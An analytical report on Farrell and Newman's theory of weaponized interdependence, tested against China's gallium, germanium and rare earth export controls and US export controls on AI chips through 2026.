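# Abraham Newman on China's gallium, germanium and rare earth controls and American leverage over AI chips

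## What is weaponized interdependence, and why did Newman expect other states to copy it?

Weaponized interdependence is a state's use of central points in economic networks to spy on other states or coerce them. The American government has done this by reading international bank messages and by banning sales of advanced chips to China. The political scientists Abraham Newman of Georgetown University and Henry Farrell of Johns Hopkins University coined the term, and they have argued since 2019 that states that face such pressure are likely to start treating networks as weapons too. The main test of that argument is China's restrictions on exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, which began in 2023. Chipmakers need some of these materials, so the outcome also affects how long the United States can decide who gets the hardware for artificial intelligence.

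### From bank messages to a theory

The idea grew out of research on SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries the messages banks use to tell one another to move money. In an interview with the economist Paul Krugman (2026), *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell said that he and Newman had just finished a book on privacy disputes between the United States and the European Union when Newman remarked that nobody had written about SWIFT's role in geopolitics.

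Farrell and Newman (2019) set out the theory in *Weaponized Interdependence*, an article in *International Security* that traces SWIFT's history. A group of European and American banks built SWIFT in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by the bank now called Citibank. They wanted cheaper and safer transactions and were not thinking about state power. By 2016 SWIFT linked some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. In 1992 it refused an international anti-money-laundering body's request for its records. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT, which could hardly resist because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia, and American officials began to trace terrorist money through the messages. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, forbade SWIFT to serve a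 list of Iranian banks, which locked them out of the international payment system.

### Hubs, watching and shutting out

Newman and Farrell explain such episodes with network theory, which describes a network as nodes (here banks, firms or internet exchanges) and the ties between them. New members tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties. A bank, for example, gains most from joining the messaging system that other banks use, and its joining makes the system more attractive to the next bank. Economies of scale also favor concentration. Over time a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic, and they are hard to displace because a challenger would have to persuade many users to move together. Newman and Farrell argue that these imbalances last, whereas Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, the best-known earlier theorists of interdependence, had expected them to shrink as the gaps in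 a network filled.

A hub gives a state power only if the state has physical or legal jurisdiction over it, and has domestic laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub's operators. The state can then read other people's transactions as they pass through the hub, which the authors call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few guards observe everyone. Or it can shut others out, which is the chokepoint effect. A chokepoint is a point in a supply chain or network that others must pass through and that a state can close to them.

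The United States used SWIFT both to gather information and to cut countries off, but it used the internet, the article's other case, only to gather information. Much of the world's traffic ran through American companies, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying service, collected it on a vast scale. But Washington had committed itself to keeping online commerce free of government control and had few legal means of ordering companies to cut other countries off. This contrast is the best evidence in the article that domestic institutions matter as well as network position, although two cases are a modest test, and Farrell and Newman call it a "plausibility probe".

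They also limit the theory in ways that matter for minerals. They distinguish network power from the older kind of dependence, in which one country buys a good from another and has no substitute supplier. Oil falls outside the theory because it has too many sellers for any single point of control. Metals fit only to the extent that a hard-to-replace step, such as refining, is concentrated in one country.

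Other writers define weaponized interdependence more loosely. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, a volume he edited with Farrell and Newman, defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network for bargaining advantage. In *Weaponized Interdependence, U.S. Economic Statecraft, and Chinese Grand Strategy*, former senior State Department official Christopher Ford (2024) goes further, arguing that both centralization and the capacity to exploit it come in degrees, and that governments can deliberately build up either one. The looser definition easily covers minerals, but it also makes the theory harder to refute.

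### The American controls on chips

The United States took the same approach to chips from 2018, using export controls, which are legal rules that forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence to do so. In April of that year it barred American firms from selling to ZTE, a partly state-owned Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment that had breached an agreement over sanctions violations. ZTE could not build its products without American chips, so the ban threatened its survival.

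Huawei, a larger Chinese company in the same business, proved harder to hurt. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign buyers that American firms need a licence to sell to. Edward Fishman, a former State Department and Treasury official, writes that this had little effect on Huawei's business, in an extract that The Wire China published from his book *Chokepoints* (2025). American chipmakers that had moved production abroad could still sell to Huawei, he explains, and their competitors in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan faced no restriction.

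Officials found a remedy in the foreign direct product rule, a 1959 regulation that extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. In May 2020 the Commerce Department issued a version aimed at Huawei. Regardless of the share of American parts in a chip, a manufacturer now needed a licence to sell it to Huawei if it had used American design software or machine tools, as virtually every maker of advanced chips did. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, had to choose between the American tools it needed to run its factories and Huawei, its second-largest customer after Apple, which provided more than 15 percent of its revenue. Two months later the British government, which had rebuffed a personal appeal from President Trump, barred Huawei from Britain's 5G mobile network, though by Fishman's account China's new security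 law for Hong Kong also influenced the decision.

According to Ford, officials at the State and Commerce departments were looking for such points, under the name "chokepoint analysis", long before they had heard Newman and Farrell's term. They restricted the software for designing high-end chips, which American firms nearly monopolized. They also pressed the Netherlands to limit sales of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on chips and which only a Dutch company could supply. They did not restrict cheaper chips, because China could buy those elsewhere and American companies spent the profits on research. The Biden administration then used the foreign direct product rule against Russia and, in October 2022, against China as a whole, as part of controls on advanced AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips.

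It is uncertain whether the theory influenced any of this. The historian Chris Miller, in *Chip War* (2022), quotes an American official who called weaponized interdependence "a beautiful thing". Farrell, writing alone in his newsletter, takes the remark as a sign that the idea played some role in the first Trump administration's thinking, though he adds that the official either had not read the article's conclusion or did not think it important. Ford's recollection suggests that at least some officials reached the idea independently.

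### The prediction of 2019

In that conclusion, Farrell and Newman wrote that states under pressure, or afraid of coming under it, would probably begin to think about networks strategically. These states might isolate themselves, turn network effects back on the stronger power, or in some circumstances reshape the networks to make themselves less vulnerable or others more vulnerable. This follows because a state stays in a network that someone else controls as long as it gains more than it loses, and every use of a chokepoint makes other members expect to lose more. They already had an example in the ban on ZTE, which seemed to have made Beijing seriously reconsider China's reliance on foreign chipmakers. Farrell told Krugman in 2026 that he and Newman had never thought the arrangement was stable unless the power using it was extremely careful.

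The passage is hedged, and Farrell and Newman said outright that they offered no precise predictions about strategy. They thought the greatest danger to American power was that European allies would defect, which would bring rapid change because those allies were the most likely to control key hubs or build their own. The article describes China as a state that "increasingly" enjoyed the advantages of network position, but it does not predict controls on minerals. When Farrell writes of the turn to Chinese rare earth controls that the prediction "has come true", he claims more than he and Newman did in 2019.

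The prediction is loosely worded, but it would count against it if China had kept relying on foreign chips after 2018 as before. Some early signs did not favour Newman. Fishman describes the blowback during Trump's first term as surprisingly limited, and Xi Jinping's threats as more bark than bite. European governments also set up a barter channel called INSTEX so that their companies could trade with Iran beyond the reach of American sanctions. Ford reports that it handled a single transaction before it closed, because no sensible company would risk its access to American finance. This fits what Newman and Farrell say about the staying power of hubs, but it is evidence against any strong claim that coercion soon breaks networks apart.

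Newman's argument would be damaged more by evidence that China would have built its own chokepoints whatever Washington did. Ford believes something close to this. He thinks deliberately building "leverage webs" is central to Chinese grand strategy, and points to the Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of infrastructure projects abroad that ties each partner country to China more than to the others. He also cites the policy of "dual circulation", which he reads as an attempt to reduce China's dependence on foreign trade while keeping foreigners dependent on China. China's informal squeeze on rare earth supplies to Japan in 2010 lends his view some support, because it came eight years before the ban on ZTE. If Ford is right, China already wanted this kind of leverage, though American controls may have taught it a legal technique.

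### How China learned

The main evidence on the Chinese side comes from *Driven to Self-Reliance* (2025), an article in *International Studies Quarterly* that Tan and Dallas wrote with Newman and Farrell. *Driven to Self-Reliance* attributes China's turn towards doing without foreign technology, after decades of joining in international innovation, to a "knowledge shock", an unexpected event that appears to reveal something new about the risks or gains of dependence. Chinese ministries had long disagreed, with the military and the main planning agency worried about security while the commerce and foreign ministries saw more to gain from openness. A shock gave the leadership a focal point for bringing them into line.

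To look for such moments the authors turned to official newspapers, which in China reflect views within the party and the state, and some of which circulate mainly among officials or soldiers. From a database of more than 650 papers they took every article from January 2005 to December 2021 with "innovation", "technology" or "science and technology" in its title, dropped those that dealt with COVID-19 or vaccines, and kept only papers that the database covered throughout. That left 482,220 articles. (The abstract gives the number as over half a million, a slip that Farrell later corrected.) They then charted, month by month, how common two groups of terms were:

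| Theme | Terms | Event that the authors expected to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology security | "information security", "network security", "data sovereignty" | Snowden revelations, from June 2013 |
| Decoupling | "chokepoint", "self-reliance", "indigenous research", "technological independence and strengthening" | American technology restrictions, from April 2018 |

Both expectations held. Use of security terms jumped after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed how American technology companies helped the agency spy, and it stayed higher than before. Decoupling terms began to climb in April 2018, the month of the order against ZTE, and spiked again when Huawei went on the Entity List in May 2019. Over the same years, use of the phrases "international cooperation" and "external liberalization" levelled off and then declined. Before each shock, the worry appeared mostly in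 specialist security newspapers, but afterwards it spread to general, economic and technical ones. The *Science and Technology Daily* had given far more space to international cooperation before 2018, but in the month of the ZTE order it compared reliance on foreign core technology to begging for alms.

Newspaper language can be mere rhetoric, so Tan and colleagues also counted terms in documents of the party's Central Committee, the legislature and the State Council, and found similar rises. Institutions changed too. In 2014 Xi took the chair of a new leading group on network security, and in 2023 the party created a central commission for science and technology. Tan and colleagues also consider whether Xi's rise explains the pattern, but the dates fit poorly. He took over the party in November 2012, and the language did not shift at once. As late as March 2013 he was calling for more exchange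 with foreign technology, and he began to speak regularly of information and network security only after the Snowden documents had appeared. Slow changes in the balance of power also don't explain such abrupt jumps well.

This is good evidence about timing but weaker evidence about motive. Farrell acknowledges in *Why China is going it alone on technology*, a post in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, that "This is correlation, not causation." He allows that China might have ended up in much the same place if Washington had spared ZTE and Huawei. The tariff war between the two countries also began in 2018, and a monthly word count cannot fully separate its effect from that of the chip bans. Official newspapers record what leaders wanted their subordinates to hear, so the charts would look the same if a leadership that already favoured self-reliance had used the ZTE affair to overrule its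 own ministries. The authors partly concede this when they write that it will usually be impossible to tell a real change of belief from a defeat of one set of agencies by another.

The study is also about defence, since the articles it examines use "chokepoint" to mean a foreign hold on China. They end in 2021, before Beijing restricted gallium or germanium. The study therefore supports the part of the 2019 prediction about states isolating themselves, but does not show whether China later used the networks against the United States in return.

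## How did China restrict gallium, germanium and rare earths, and what happened?

Newman and Farrell argue that a country that owns minerals also needs laws and agencies to exploit them. Their example is China's 2010 dispute with Japan, in which they think China had a strong position but lacked the means to exploit it systematically. That September, during a quarrel over the Senkaku Islands, which China calls the Diaoyu, Japanese companies reported that they could not get rare earths out of Chinese ports. Rare earths are seventeen metallic elements, some of them needed for strong magnets, and Japan's electronics industry relied on them. The journalist Browne (2025), in *The US is paying the price for complacency with China*, writes that Chinese companies stopped the shipments without a public announcement. Farrell notes that because the ban was informal, some observers doubted that China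 had introduced systematic restrictions at all. The Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) describes the ban as short-lived and not immediately effective. In 2014 the World Trade Organization ruled against China's export restrictions.

### How China built the means

A 1986 law made all of China's mineral resources state property, and during the 1990s the government brought rare earths under taxes, licences and quotas. A national plan for 2016 to 2020 listed gallium, germanium and rare earths among the "advantageous minerals" of which China had a surplus. But the rules on exports were fragmented. The Ministry of Commerce drafted a single export control law in 2017, and China adopted it in October 2020. According to Carnegie, Article 44 of the law authorizes enforcement abroad, and Article 48 allows countermeasures against any country that abuses export controls to China's detriment.

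Carnegie describes the Chinese system as modelled in many respects on American practice, which fits Newman's argument that China learned from being a target. But the first draft of the law came before the ZTE order of April 2018, so that order can't have started the process, though it may have shaped later revisions.

More detailed regulations on dual-use items, which are goods with both civilian and military uses, took effect on December 1, 2024. They merged several lists of controlled goods and forbidden users and let the ministry act when someone in a third country passes Chinese goods on to a forbidden buyer.

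China also tried to stop others from copying its refining industry. In December 2023 the ministry banned exports of machinery for making rare earth magnets, which Carnegie compares to the American-backed restrictions on chipmaking machines. The ban also covered technology for extracting and separating rare earths, according to *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Farrell thinks the aim is to keep the chokepoint for as long as possible.

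Licensing gave the Chinese government information it had not had in 2010. According to a note by the law firm Winston & Strawn, *China Places Export Controls on Raw Materials Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023), an exporter of gallium or germanium must submit the sales contract, a technical description of the goods, documents identifying the importer and final user, and a certificate of what the goods are for. Carnegie describes the early licences as "mapping tools" with which officials measured outflows and the impact on industry. This resembles what Newman and Farrell call the panopticon effect, although the Chinese government gets the information by demanding paperwork rather than by watching transactions. Farrell points out that the Biden administration did something similar in 2021, when it asked TSMC and other chip firms for data about their customers and threatened to compel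 them if they refused.

### From licences to a ban

China announced its first export licensing requirements for gallium and germanium on July 3, 2023. They took effect on August 1 and applied to exports to every country. Winston & Strawn read them as a response to the chip controls that the United States and its allies had imposed since 2022, and the Dutch government had announced new limits on chipmaking equipment only three days earlier. The Internet Governance Project's *What will China's new export controls achieve* (2023) mentions reports that the requirements were a bargaining move before a visit by the US Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen. The two explanations are compatible. Later in 2023, after Washington had tightened its chip rules again, China added graphite, which is used in batteries. It added antimony, a metal used in ammunition and night-vision equipment, in September 2024.

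Newman and Farrell's 2023 and 2025 essays in *Foreign Affairs* do not name gallium or germanium, so mostly other writers have applied the theory to these metals. The French institute Ifri (2023) did so within weeks of the announcement and concluded that "not all chokepoints are created equal."

On December 2, 2024, the Biden administration restricted 24 types of chipmaking equipment and put 140 Chinese companies on the Entity List. China's Ministry of Commerce responded directly the next day with Announcement No. 46. Its first clause prohibits exports of dual-use items to American military users or for military purposes. The second stated that China would in principle refuse to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond to anyone in the United States, and would examine graphite sales more strictly. CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical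 Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* notes that China had never before aimed mineral restrictions at the United States alone. The ban also covered companies in other countries that buy the minerals from China and transfer them to American firms, a provision that Thomson Reuters' *China export ban of critical minerals to the US* describes as new in Chinese export regulation.

### Rare earths and goods made abroad

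In 2025 the trigger for China's restrictions changed from American chip controls to tariffs. In February China restricted tungsten and several other metals in response to new American tariffs. On April 4, after President Trump had announced tariffs on most of the world, it required licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. *China suspends export controls*, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, shows that the requirement also covers their alloys and compounds and the magnets that contain them. Because tariffs do not work through a chokepoint, the April measure is weaker evidence than the 2024 ban for the claim that coercion through networks provokes more coercion of the same kind.

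The October measures fit the claim better. On September 29, 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later, China announced export controls on five more rare earths, as well as on processing equipment, battery materials and industrial diamonds. A Chinese spokesman presented them partly as a response to the American rule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

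The most far-reaching restriction was China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which would require foreign companies to get Chinese permission to ship certain goods from one foreign country to another. According to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), the notice contains Chinese versions of two American rules, the foreign direct product rule and the "de minimis" rule. The latter covers foreign goods when content from the country imposing the controls exceeds a set share of their value.

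| Point of comparison | American rules | China's October 2025 notice |
|---|---|---|
| Technology used abroad | Chips and other goods made with American software or tools | Listed rare earth goods made with certain extraction, smelting, magnet-making or recycling technologies |
| Content in foreign goods | Usually more than 25 percent of value for sales to China; no minimum for some chipmaking machines | 0.1 percent of value or more, for listed magnets, parts that contain them and coating materials |
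| Subsidiaries of listed companies | From 50 percent ownership | From 50 percent ownership |
| Logic chips (processors) | Production at 16 or 14 nanometers and below | Production or research at 14 nanometers and below |
| Memory chips | Flash memory with 128 layers or more | Memory with 256 layers or more |
| Artificial intelligence | Licences for advanced AI chips sold to China | Case-by-case review of materials for AI research with potential military uses |

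Chris McGuire, who worked on technology controls at Biden's National Security Council, said in an interview that China's rules "very much mirrored" the American ones (Schneider and Ottinger 2025, *EMERGENCY POD*). Farrell calls the copying deliberate.

There are differences too. Mayer Brown observes that the Chinese rules take in a wide range of commercial goods without reference to their national security applications. Nor do they grip the chip industry at the same place. The American rule of 2020 governed the chips that TSMC made for Huawei, whereas the Chinese list names magnets, parts containing magnets, and the materials that chipmakers use to coat wafers. A chipmaker would have felt the rule mainly through its suppliers, each of which would have needed a permit. (The compliance form attached to the notice is worded more broadly and seems to reach some finished products, so the outer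 limit of the rule is unclear.)

Enforcement is probably the largest difference. TSMC obeyed Washington because it needed American tools, and McGuire doubted that China had an equivalent threat. China could ask to inspect TSMC's plants in Taiwan, which would be unlikely to work, or bar TSMC's chips from China, which would hurt China more. Carnegie had judged eight months earlier that the ministry probably lacked the practical ability to enforce the 2024 ban abroad. Nobody has been able to check, because the clauses on foreign-made goods, the part of Chinese policy that most resembles the foreign direct product rule, have never been in force. They were due to start on December 1, 2025, but China suspended them in November.

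China's main measures followed American ones, but Medeiros and Polk (2025) think they serve purposes besides retaliation. In their account, China appears to be using export controls to keep other countries dependent on its technology, extend its legal reach and promote innovation at home. If so, an American concession might end a particular ban without ending China's wider use of export controls.

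### Volumes, prices and detours

China's hold on gallium comes from processing, not geology. The metal occurs in tiny concentrations in bauxite, the ore of aluminum, and refiners recover it as a by-product. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, puts China's share of primary production in 2025 at 99 percent, or about 900 tonnes. Japan and Russia together produced about 9 tonnes, and Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany had stopped primary production by 2016. The quantities are so small that American imports of the metal were worth only about $15 million in 2025.

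The 2023 licences raised prices before they caused any serious shortage. Gallium's price in China rose from $240 per kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025), because buyers elsewhere could not easily rebuild their stocks when every export needed a committed end user. The effects were much larger after the December 2024 ban. Hart and Funaiole, in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, report that China's exports of unwrought gallium to all countries fell 94 percent in 2025. The price outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, more than three times its level at the start of 2025, while the price inside China held steady.

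American manufacturers nevertheless kept working. Schnebele estimates that the United States used 19,000 kilograms of gallium in 2025, slightly more than the year before, and that its imports of the metal more than doubled to 25,000 kilograms. Much of this came from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, none of which Hart and Funaiole count as a primary producer. These countries recycle scrap from chip factories, so the supply still depends indirectly on Chinese gallium. Imports of gallium arsenide wafers, the discs on which some chips are made, fell from 424,000 kilograms in 2022 to an estimated 110,000 in 2025. But most of that drop came in 2023, and China only began requiring licences in August of that year.

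Some gallium and germanium still reached the United States through third countries after 2023, according to experts cited by S&P Global. It also cites a consultant who says that China used to be quite tolerant of this. In 2025 an American company reported that Chinese suppliers were labelling gallium as other materials and sending it by indirect routes, according to Hart and Funaiole. The evidence is clearest for antimony. BNN Bloomberg's *How US buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (2025), a Reuters report, found that Thailand and Mexico had become two of China's top three export markets for antimony, although each has only one smelter. It also found that American imports of antimony, gallium and germanium were on course to match or exceed pre-ban levels, at higher prices.

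In November 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a total ban on gallium and germanium could cost the American economy $3.4 billion. That estimate assumed Chinese metal would stop arriving, but up to mid-2025 enough got through to prevent that. The record price in 2026 suggests that less may have arrived by indirect routes since then.

Germanium gives China less control than gallium does. China made 68 percent of germanium products in 2022, but 90 percent of gallium products, according to a 2023 article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). The Internet Governance Project, citing the US Geological Survey, says germanium is also easier to replace and recycle, and Carnegie sees clearer prospects for new germanium production in Canada and the United States.

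The rare earth licences of April 2025 did more damage, and did it faster. China accounts for about 70 percent of rare earth mining and 90 percent of refining, according to the European Values Center's *The Middle East Has Oil, China Has Rare Earths*, and carmakers need large numbers of rare earth magnets. Chris Miller, interviewed alongside McGuire, said the magnet controls had a big impact on the automotive sector, and that the White House was very sensitive to any disruption there in April and May. *China Inc. Tightens The Rare-Earth Noose* (Bryce, 2025) reports that companies in Europe halted production seven times in August 2025 for lack of Chinese rare earths, and that a business chamber expected nearly 50 stoppages in September. Bryce is a commentator relaying other people's figures, and the September number was a forecast, so it is better evidence of alarm among businesses than of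 actual damage.

In June 2026 China shipped 1,700 tonnes of rare earths and related products to the United States, 49 percent less than in June 2025, and 1,600 tonnes to Japan, down 43.8 percent. Shipments to the Netherlands rose by 121.4 percent, which might reflect rerouting or goods passing through a large port. These customs figures, from China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026), cover a single month and combine elements that need a licence with elements that don't.

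### What the metals do in AI hardware

The processors that train and run AI models are made mainly of silicon. Gallium matters mostly for the equipment around them. Gallium nitride chips handle electric power in data centers, and gallium arsenide goes into lasers, including some that carry data between servers. By Schnebele's figures, integrated circuits account for 73 percent of American gallium use and devices that emit or detect light for 26 percent. The circuits are used in high-performance computers and telecommunications as well as weapons, but it is in many defense applications that gallium compounds have no effective substitute. Germanium's main uses include optical fiber, which data centers need, and infrared lenses.

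Rare earths are used in the magnets inside chipmaking machines and in some "sputtering targets", blocks of material from which a machine knocks off atoms to coat a wafer with a thin film. Miller pointed out that the volumes are very small and that many companies have stockpiles. If China stopped selling magnets, he said, existing chip factories would not stop running, though building new machines might become more complicated. He was less sure about the targets, because nobody had tested how strong China's position was.

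CSIS, by contrast, called gallium and germanium the two most vital minerals for the next generation of advanced chips when it wrote about the 2024 ban. Its example was high-performance chips for defense, where gallium and germanium increasingly replace silicon, but that is a different market from AI processors. There is evidence so far of higher gallium prices and interrupted car production, but not of an AI chip shortage. China's minerals therefore give it leverage over American decisions about AI hardware mainly because it can use them to threaten other industries.

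### The truce

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025 and agreed to de-escalate, but their governments described the result differently. The White House announced that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and said this meant "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023." China's Ministry of Commerce suspended the October rules and the second clause of Announcement No. 46 for a year, but its notice on gallium did not mention the 2023 licensing requirements.

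The narrower Chinese version has proved more accurate. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers at plants in China, said in its results for the last quarter of 2025 that it had generally received permits for customers in Asia and Europe, but none for gallium arsenide bound for the United States. Hart and Funaiole consider several explanations: a backlog of applications, real concern about military use, a wish to favour Chinese chip firms, and a wish to keep leverage in negotiations. A backlog should have delayed permits for all destinations, so AXT's experience counts against that explanation, but it doesn't show which of the others matters most.

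China also kept punishing individual companies. In February 2026 it put 20 Japanese entities, including the carmaker Subaru, on a watch list. In June it added ten American firms to its export control list, including the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, in retaliation for an expanded American list of Chinese military companies, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back*. In July it banned dual-use exports to 14 European entities, some of which make materials for specialized chips and lasers. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026) links that step to European sanctions on Chinese companies the day before. China also bars foreign companies from passing Chinese dual-use goods to the 14, so it is still asserting authority over trade outside its borders while the October rules are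 on hold.

In October 2025 Farrell thought China was unlikely to withdraw those rules, but expected the bureaucracy behind them to survive if it did. China suspended the rules within weeks, and the bureaucracy survived. On November 9, 2026, the day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On November 24 it extended the suspension of the gallium and germanium ban to January 27, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

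The April 2025 licences for seven rare earths remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ban on sales to American military users also remains. General licensing requirements are still in place too, said Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The day after the second extension, Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20 percent on China. The wider trade truce expires on January 10.

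## How long can American leverage over AI hardware last?

The truce restrains Washington too, because the United States suspended a new export rule of its own in return for China's suspensions. Shortly before that exchange, Newman and Farrell argued in "The Weaponized World Economy" (*Foreign Affairs*, September/October 2025) that American leverage was no longer one-sided. They cited a speech in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio admitted that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths. In a passage that Farrell reproduces in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, published on Programmable Mutter, they write that the United States was "ratcheting back its own threats" so that rivals would not cripple vital parts of its economy.

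They also argue that other countries are building technological "stacks" that buyers may come to prefer to American ones. They use "stack" to mean a set of technologies and services that reinforce one another, so that using one draws a buyer to the rest. In AI, a Chinese company that can't buy chips from Nvidia, the American firm that designs most AI chips, has a reason to buy Huawei's and write its software for them. Retaliation could weaken American controls within months, while a rival stack would take many years to do so.

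### What Washington gave up for magnets

In April 2025 the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths the same month. The two governments agreed in Geneva in May to cut tariffs, but American manufacturers kept running short of rare earths and some began to shut down operations. According to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*, China was delaying export licences to bring the United States back to the negotiating table.

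On May 29 Washington restricted sales of chip design software to China. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes this as a response to the delayed licences. Negotiators then met in London and settled a framework on June 11. President Trump said that under it China would resume exports of rare earths and magnets. On July 2 the Commerce Department withdrew the software restriction in a letter to Synopsys (2025), one of the three leading suppliers. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) reported the withdrawal as part of carrying out the deal.

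Washington clearly dropped the software restriction as part of an exchange, but it gave up little. It had imposed the restriction only five weeks earlier, in response to the licence delays, so dropping it mostly put both sides back where they had been. The H20 restriction matters more to Newman's argument because its official purpose was to keep China from getting advanced AI chips.

Nvidia announced on July 14 that the US government had assured it of licences to sell the H20 in China again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters the next day, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (Malay Mail, 2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in Geneva and London, according to a letter of protest to the Commerce Department from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025). Lutnick said more explicitly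 on July 23 that the United States had offered to remove the H20 controls if China loosened its restrictions on magnets, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick China Export Controls on Table in Stockholm* (2025).

Other evidence complicates this account. Around the time of the London talks, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, ruled out easing the H20 limits, according to the technology site Wccftech. When China's Commerce Ministry confirmed the framework in late June, its statement did not explicitly mention rare earths, as Fortune (2025) noted. Lutnick also gave reasons unrelated to magnets. He said the H20 was by then only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and comparable to Huawei's best, and that the aim was to sell China enough that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", as quoted in a later Fortune article (2025). Nvidia's chief executive,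 Jensen Huang, had met Trump days before the announcement.

The H20 decision was probably part of the deal in some form, since two cabinet members said so and Bessent had taken part in the talks. But China had promised to resume magnet exports a month before Nvidia's announcement, and no published text lists the chips as a term of the deal. Calling the sale a trade concession may also have helped officials defend a decision they wanted for commercial reasons.

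Events in autumn 2025 support Newman's argument more firmly. China imposed new controls that October in response to a US rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, and the United States suspended the rule for a year to get the controls lifted. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, adds that Washington also began to ease restrictions on Nvidia's advanced chips. Washington gave way to Chinese rules on foreign-made goods before they had taken effect. Setser, in *Weaponizing Interdependence*, thinks China's use of its mineral supply chains in 2025 set a precedent more important in many ways than Trump's tariffs.

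### Looser sales, tighter policing

In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H20 but older than the Blackwell and Rubin generations. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, put this into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau had denied licences for such chips by default, but it now reviews each application on its merits. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the easier treatment appears to require that the chips first enter the United States and incur a 25 percent tariff.

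Later measures in 2026 dealt with Chinese companies that got better chips by other means. On May 31 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stated that exporters need a licence to supply the foreign branches of companies headquartered in China. That requirement dated from 2023, but the government had since stopped enforcing a broader Biden-era rule on chip exports. Quartz (2026) reports that the issue was whether Chinese AI firms had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to acquire Blackwell chips without licences.

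Renting was a larger gap, because a Chinese company that could not legally buy a top Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in a foreign data center, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* explains. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. News reports differ on which data centers it covers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes them as data centers in countries under American arms embargoes, which include China. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) describes them as data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies. The second description better fits the rule's stated aim of keeping companies headquartered in "countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips. Johnson also reports that sellers will need new licences for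 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on.

The rule came out during a scandal over which Jensen Huang lost his job for eleven days. The scandal centers on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power and was one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. Johnson says that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. On November 23 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other entities on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and nobody has established how many chips reached China.

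Before it blacklisted Megaspeed, Washington had added nobody to the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, since October 2025, a gap that covered most of the truce (Faisal, 2026, *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, promised continued support for American enforcement, but said of chips that passed through his country to others, "obviously we cannot investigate all that's happening in these countries" (*Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed*, 2026). Farrell and Newman's theory requires a state to have jurisdiction over a hub. The United States has jurisdiction over Nvidia, but once a chip is in a warehouse in Southeast Asia, Washington depends on other governments to enforce its controls.

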